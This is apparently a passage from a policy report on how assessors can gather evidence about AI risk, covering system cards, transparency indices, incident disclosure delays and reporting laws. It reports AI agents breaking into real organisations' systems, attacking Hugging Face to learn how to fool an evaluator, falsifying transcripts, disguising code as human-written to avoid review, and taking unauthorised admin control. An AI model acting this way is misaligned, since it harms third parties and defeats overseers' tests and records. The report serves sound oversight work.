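Five days before the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic published a different measure of how AI was changing its research. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Led" means that the model does a task from beginning to end under human supervision. In more than 90% of the work, AI either leads or collaborates with people. These levels of AI involvement come from a scale by Epoch AI.

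Anthropic has published the scale but not the records it rates with it. It has also acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. This is understandable, because no human team could read so many records in a reasonable time. But a model that rates another model's work might accept claims of success without checking them, and the June sample shows that such claims are sometimes false. Human experts could check the ratings on a random sample of tasks without publishing the tasks.

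Even an accurate index would not show how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and AI does all of that work instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI may also speed up the other tasks, but the index does not measure by how much. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is therefore striking, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that the pace has not doubled.

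### Why the cards are still worth reading

System cards come out much sooner than the alternatives. Anthropic published the card for Opus 5.5 on the same day as its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), so outsiders could start criticising the tests as soon as they could use the model. Cards also contain details that nobody outside the company could have collected, such as the sample of everyday mistakes.

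Many of the findings are unwelcome to the company. In the June card, Anthropic says that a determined and highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also describes a case where the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In September, the company reported that in tests of work with software tools, without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

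Anthropic published embarrassing results about Mythos 5 that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. But such results can also support a conclusion that is convenient for the developer. Anthropic uses the model's everyday mistakes as part of its argument that Mythos 5 cannot replace its researchers.

Developers also correct their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had also trained on public test questions, and added that the reported scores came from a separate set on which the model had not trained. Outsiders would have struggled to find this mistake without seeing the training data.

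In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic disclosed a fault in a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The results depended on which type of processor each run got. When every run used the same type, the score for Mythos Preview rose from 42 to 61 times the original speed and the score for Opus 4.7 rose from 35 to 51, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 16. Anthropic also found that it had printed the wrong score for Sonnet 4.6. A careful reader might have noticed that error because the score was identical to the one for Opus 4.5, but finding the processor fault required Anthropic's own records.

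## How disclosure differs between companies and countries

Anthropic's system cards are detailed, but most developers publish much less. Several research groups now score companies on what they disclose, which helps assessors see where evidence is most lacking.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, also called general-purpose models, on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern how a company built its main model, 30 the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 what happens after release. A company gets one point for each question it answers adequately in public. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89% of the answers. The companies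 could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The companies' final transparency scores averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, and none of them makes the strongest models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies disclosed the least about how they trained the models that probably used the most computing power, so the average slightly overstates openness at the frontier.

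A few of the individual questions matter more to an assessor than the total score. Publishing risk tests earns the same single point as naming the company that supplied the computers. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

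The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the real drop is probably smaller. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the previous questions unchanged and made several others stricter, and only half as many companies submitted their own reports. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the drop in October but advised caution because of the new criteria. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training. The scores are also becoming dated, as they cover models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

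The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. Anthropic's first, mistaken statement about its ARC-AGI training data would have looked just as open to a scorer as the corrected one. For some questions, a company earns the point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the firm that does, which is fair to the company but still leaves the assessor without the information.

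### AI agents and safety frameworks

Disclosure is thinner still for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including 8 about safety. It found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). It found no safety results from the company itself for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

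Only four of these agents had their own system card. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for their models, but those cards cannot show how a model behaves once another company has given it new tools and permissions.

Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. This distinction is useful because the researchers may have missed a document. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

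Other surveys compare *safety frameworks*, documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. The evaluation also found that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

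The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba and Z.ai both received a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral both received an F.

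These grades are harder to check than the scores of Wan and colleagues, because they are averages of expert opinions and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The "information sharing" grade also covers more than information sharing. One of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and another is whether it took part in the institute's survey. A company that disagreed with the statement could therefore lose credit, however much it published.

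### What Chinese developers publish

Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba and DeepSeek an average of 29 points. American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5, but without Writer the remaining seven averaged about 31, so the national difference in total scores is small. The larger difference is in what companies disclose. This table shows the share of points that six companies earned on four topics.

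| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Computing power for training | 11% | 44% | 22% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks and risk tests | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Monitoring after release, including incidents | 0% | 0% | 29% | 43% | 71% | 57% |

The two Chinese companies described their models fairly well but disclosed almost nothing about risks or events after release. OpenAI did the reverse. Meta is American, but its scores look more like DeepSeek's than OpenAI's, and it published the weights of the model in this survey. So the pattern may have as much to do with releasing weights as with nationality.

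Evidence about dangerous-capability tests is similarly thin. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for risk assessment, the same grade Mistral received, but credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute reports that none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is older, lists twelve such frameworks, none of them from a Chinese developer.

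Staufer and colleagues, however, count Z.ai as the only Chinese company in their sample with a framework. Their category is broader and includes general standards for responsible AI, which probably explains the disagreement. Assessors who repeat either finding without its definition could mislead readers.

The most systematic Chinese evidence on dangerous abilities comes from organisations that do not sell the leading models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, published the first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. It covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI research without human control. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated version in February 2026.

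Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs its own tests on models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, these tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI repeats the tests over time so that readers can follow trends. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the results for early 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. An international panel can use these tests to compare Chinese and American models by the same method, which it could not do with the companies' own documents.

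The largest gap is in disclosure of incidents. Alibaba and DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring after release, a topic that includes disclosure of security incidents and misuse. They may still keep records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) points out that Chinese rules require incident reporting, which in some respects gives companies there a stronger baseline of accountability than Western companies have. But a report to a Chinese authority does not help an international panel unless somebody publishes it.

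Researchers may also have missed documents. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra search, and two native speakers checked the work of Staufer and colleagues. Both teams still warn that they may have understated what companies publish in other languages.

### What open weights make up for

Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of leading models, which partly makes up for their thin documentation. Anyone with suitable hardware can test these models and inspect their internal activity. Outsiders can also remove a model's refusals through further training, so they do not need privileged access to measure what it would do without safeguards. They can keep the exact version they tested, which makes replication much easier.

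Governments have tested Chinese models whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute did so in July 2026. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safety training, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone who suspects an American agency of bias against a Chinese competitor can download the same model, in any country, and test it themselves.

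Outsiders can learn much less about a model's history from its weights. They can look for signs that the model has memorised a text, but they cannot reconstruct the full training data or how the developer filtered it. The weights also contain no records of failed tests, near misses or stronger models that the company has kept private.

Open weights also don't show how people use the model. Even the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. But Alibaba and DeepSeek also offer apps and paid online access, so they should have usage logs for those services and could publish summaries. Wan and colleagues gave neither company any points for usage data. An assessor can therefore learn quite well what an open-weight Chinese model can do, but almost nothing about how often it has caused harm.

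### How uneven disclosure distorts a comparison

Differences in disclosure could mislead an assessor. If developers A and B each have 10 incidents in a year, but A discloses 8 and B discloses 2, an assessor who counts disclosed incidents would rank A as four times as risky as B, although the two are equally risky.

The error can also hide a real difference. If B had 40 incidents and disclosed 20% of them, it would report 8, the same as A. B would then look no riskier than A despite having had four times as many incidents.

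Openness scores cannot correct incident counts for differences in disclosure, because no survey has measured what share of its incidents any company discloses. IBM's 95 points, for example, do not mean that it discloses 95% of its incidents. Ranking developers by raw counts would also reward those that disclose less.

Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. An agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had information in only one field and no known incidents. It may be safer, or outsiders may know less about it. Manus also had information in only one field but did have known problems, so disclosing little does not always prevent problems from becoming public.

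### Estimating the hidden total from two lists

Two independent lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one list has 12 incidents, a second has 8, and 4 appear on both. Half of the second list's incidents are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample, the first list probably includes about half of all incidents, so the estimated total is 12 × 8 / 4 = 24. The lists contain 16 different incidents (12 + 8 − 4), so about 8 are missing from both.

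The calculation works only if being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Two lists that rely on the same newspapers don't meet this condition, because a famous incident will probably appear on both. If the overlap rises from 4 to 6 for this reason, the estimate falls to 16, even if the real total is still 24. If one list uses English sources and the other uses Chinese ones, the estimate is too high. With only one incident in common, it would be 96.

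Even with independent lists, the method leaves out incidents that had no chance of appearing on either, such as a near miss that only the developer knows about. The result is therefore at best an estimate of the incidents outsiders could have found.

The best-known real lists are not suitable for this calculation as they stand. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recently averaged more than 300 a month. This is roughly ten times the rate, which suggests that the two lists define or count incidents differently. An analyst would first need to agree on one definition and match the entries by hand. Even then, the estimate of the hidden total would probably be too low, because both lists rely heavily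 on news reports.

### Countries and languages without any reports

Some countries have no developer that reports anything, usually because they have no major developer. Their people still use AI, mostly from foreign companies, and those companies hold the usage logs. American or Chinese companies, for example, probably hold much of the evidence about how people in Kenya use AI. Wan and colleagues scored companies on a topic that included whether they publish usage statistics by region, and the average company earned only 25% of the points. No company gave detailed figures for the total use of its main model.

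Tests in local languages can fill part of this gap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which government institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. An assessor can use the results to learn something about how an agent behaves in Kiswahili, but Kenya may not be able to repeat the test on the next model without outside help.

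This kind of dependence is common. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups designing their own tests had at most partial independence when others controlled the computers, funding or access to models. They also cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power, without which open weights are much less useful.

For such places, an assessment can report which models people can use and how those models did in any local-language tests, but not how often people come to harm. Assessors should not assume that safeguards tested in English work equally well in Kiswahili, or treat missing reports as a sign of low risk. The world map of data centres in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) handles a similar problem well by marking many African countries as having no available data instead of showing a zero.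 An international panel could do the same for incidents, with a table of countries and languages that separates "no incidents found" from "nobody has looked".

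## Incident reports and when they became public

Between April and June 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the largest American developers, broke into computer systems that belonged to other organisations. There is no sign that any of the three companies noticed at the time, so "nobody has looked" would also have been the right entry for them in the first half of 2026. The public learned of the break-ins only between late July and late September.

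In hacking tests involving the security firm Irregular, Anthropic's and Google's models each had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company, but a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models got into the systems of three real organisations. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Google's Gemini did much the same to three real companies. The article also says Irregular was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta.

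The OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The table compares these cases with the July attack on Hugging Face. All dates are in 2026, and the lag is shown as a range when only the month of the event is public.

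| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Public | Who made it public | Days from event to public | Days from developer's knowledge to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in misconfigured tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 | 6 |
| Google's Gemini in a misconfigured test | May | End of July | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked | 110–140 | About 50 |
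| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 | At least 42 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 | Public 4 days before OpenAI knew |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for the Medicare case, 84 days from 18 June to OpenAI's email of 10 September. That count pairs an American date with an Australian one, and the gap is 83 days in a single time zone. The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the email, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes.

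### How the companies found out

The first report came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked the company. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was, but thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. In fact, a developer had lost control of its own test, but anyone who classified the event that week would probably have called it misuse by a criminal.

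OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular alerted Google at the end of the month, probably as a result. OpenAI also searched billions of its own past runs and had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August.

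One company noticed an intrusion and wrote about it, which probably led to the discovery of all the earlier ones. Few other victims could have done the same. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything, and the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI.

Anthropic needed only a day to find incidents that had been in its records, in at least one case for three months or more. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about 1 in 23,500. Publishing both the number of incidents and the number of runs is useful because developers rarely do so. But the rate depends on a mistake in how certain tests were set up, so it would be wrong to apply it to Claude's ordinary work.

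OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent taking part in an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed two days later, and the activity that ended in the attack began the day after that.

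The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The date the company knew is therefore less definite than it looks in a table, because an engineer may learn of something weeks before anyone with the authority to disclose it.

### What happened after they knew

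Google told the three companies and federal authorities, but decided that public disclosure was unnecessary. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google's reasons were that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty" exercise, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the affected organisations. It did not say which Gemini model was involved. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, disagreed and said models were carrying out actual cyberattacks.

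Google's reasons might justify not alarming customers, but assessors also need to know about harmless incidents. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini, on Google's account, stopped. Leaving out the Gemini incident would make models look more reckless in this situation than they are, and would make Google look safer than its competitors. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

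In the Medicare case, OpenAI told no one in Australia about the breach for at least four weeks after finding it. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

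The documents also contain a message in which an agency official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Governments can have their own reasons for delay, such as finishing an investigation or preparing an answer to the press. Australia was therefore responsible for some of the 97 days, though OpenAI was responsible for most of them.

On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six new cases. The Medicare breach does not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication is sensible while a victim still has a security hole, but unless a law sets a deadline, assessors may learn last about the incidents that matter most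 to them.

### What the UN Panel could not count

The UN Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. By then, the Medicare breach, the Gemini test and at least the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had happened, but none was public, so the Panel could not count them.

Asking the companies would not have helped much because, as far as the public record shows, Anthropic and Google did not know about their models' break-ins, and OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach. A panel with confidential access to their incident files would have found no entry for these cases. To find them, it would have needed someone to search the transcripts, which already contained the evidence. OpenAI's warnings are the exception, since its staff had investigated the message board and the forbidden activity four days before the Panel's report came out.

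The Panel's brief on losing control of AI agents appeared on 21 September, two days before the public heard about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had known about that breach for at least 40 days.

Because incidents have taken three to five months to become public, an assessment that lists no recent ones is very weak evidence that none occurred. Disclosure may be getting faster, since the unused email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November were only a few weeks old. But one case does not establish a trend, and an event that harmed nobody is much easier to disclose than one with a victim.

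### METR's six days at OpenAI

Fortune published *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had by then promised a report but had not said when it would publish it. It then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

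The investigators saw far more than outsiders normally do. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and the contents of the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The investigators got better evidence by asking repeatedly. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. Wijk and colleagues say that they substantially expanded and revised their report each time. They estimate that they ended up with slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. If they had published after the first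 visit, their account would have been less complete, and readers could not easily have known.

There was also a good deal they could not see or were not there to examine:

- They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.
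- The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The May incidents were also out of scope.
- They did not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators had used more than 100 in a private version. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions, and their account is probably credible, but few investigators in other industries have to worry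 about whether the company will invite them again.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR's own standard for a full investigation is also higher than what it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

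Two other problems would remain even with unlimited access. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. A developer that shares every file may therefore still give outsiders a false record without knowing it.

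Despite these limits, the investigation produced a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Trying to deceive the evaluator is a more direct threat to the tests assessors rely on than stealing answers is. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, so an assessor who read only that report would not learn of the disagreement.

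### When a developer reports on attackers

Developers also publish reports, usually based on their usage logs, about people they have caught misusing their models.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic wrote that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude's output also sometimes overstated its results, for example by listing login details that did not work.

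Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report lacked *indicators of compromise*. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that security firms routinely publish. Without them, other organisations could not search their own records for signs of an attack by the same group, and outside experts could not confirm Anthropic's account.

Anthropic had said in the original announcement that it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders may have the evidence. It soon corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, but this did not address the complaint.

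The critics had a good point. Indicators could help to show that an intrusion took place and perhaps who was behind it, but not that AI did 80–90% of the work, which is the claim that made the report famous. Checking that claim would require the logs and a definition of "work", since counting commands would give a different answer from counting hours or important decisions. An assessor can reasonably cite the case as evidence that attackers used Claude in a serious operation, but should attribute the percentage to Anthropic.

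The evidence in the Hugging Face case is better because two companies reached the same conclusion from separate records, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's word. OpenAI found stolen login details among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own records.

Even a fully documented misuse report covers only attackers the developer caught. It omits those who avoided detection or ran a downloaded model on their own computers. If a company reports twice as many cases as the year before, attackers may have become more active, or the company may have got better at catching them.

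### What incident databases add

Public databases collect reports of AI incidents across companies and countries, including many that involve no frontier developer. An assessor can search them for similar cases and check the reasons for classifying an event as an incident. The OECD's monitor publishes these reasons alongside AI-generated summaries, but warns readers not to treat the information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

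Incident databases rely on public information, so they miss what has not been disclosed. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI accepted responsibility, and its summary does not name a developer. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, at least four months after the earliest of the break-ins it covers. OpenAI's internal warnings of May and June were not public at the time, so no database could have recorded them then.

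The delay also distorts trends. The four cases in the table began one a month from April to July, but two became public in July and two in September. A chart based on the dates they became public would show no cases until July. Much of that change came from companies starting to search their records, but a reader could easily conclude that AI systems suddenly became more dangerous in the summer. Databases could reduce this problem by recording separately when an event happened, when the developer found out and when the public did.

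## What the law makes developers report

Several governments now set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, but the public rarely gets to read the reports. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law. The most relevant rules for an international assessment are those of the European Union, three American states and China.

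The American laws are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share most of their wording. All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but put most duties only on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

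| Regime | Who must report | What the regulator gets | Deadline for incidents | What the public, and so a panel, can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the riskiest | Technical documents on request, incident reports, and model reports from companies that signed a code of practice | "Without undue delay", or 2–15 days under the code | A summary of the training data, and sometimes a summary of the model report |
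| California, since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Safety framework, report on each released model, yearly incident totals from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | The same, with totals from 2028 |
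| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | The same, plus the redacted audit report, with totals by 2029 |
| China, since 2023 | Public generative AI services that could influence public opinion | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | Set by separate cybersecurity rules | A list of registered services |

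### What everyone can read

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

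A panel can quote these documents freely, but they may not add much to what the most open companies already publish. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that a system card counts as a transparency report. The law requires only summaries, so Anthropic could cut its 300-page card to a small fraction of that length and still comply. The law should have more effect on companies that used to publish little.

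The California law will not make the companies' documents easy to compare. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies can therefore test for the same danger in different ways and summarise the results in different terms. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would reduce the amount of copying a panel has to do.

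A larger gap is that a company has to publish a transparency report only when it *deploys* a model, which means making it available to others for use. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a report, however capable it was.

Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A panel can therefore tell that something is missing from a document, but not whether a company left a test with embarrassing results out of its summary.

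The public can also learn a little about training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires similar disclosures. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news site, reports that the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, one of the Safety Report's writers, hopes AB 2013 will add to what SB 53 reveals. But assessors will probably need more than a summary to judge how thoroughly a company removed texts about viruses.

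### What the EU's regulator can demand

The EU puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as risk from high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the European market and spread widely. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, also requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

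Article 55 leaves most of the details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a *model report*, normally before they put a model on the European market. The report contains the company's risk analysis, test results and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes placing evaluators inside companies, states that the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

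A model report should be more useful to an assessor than a short public summary, but the AI Office receives it in confidence. The code requires companies to publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that California requires disclosure to the public, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators.

Article 91 also lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model through the usual online access or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this testing, including members of the EU's scientific panel. None of the three American laws gives a state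 agency a comparable power to test a model.

A company that refuses to cooperate or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Would the laws have caught the break-ins of 2026?

California recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Three of them require actual harm:

- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
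- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions.

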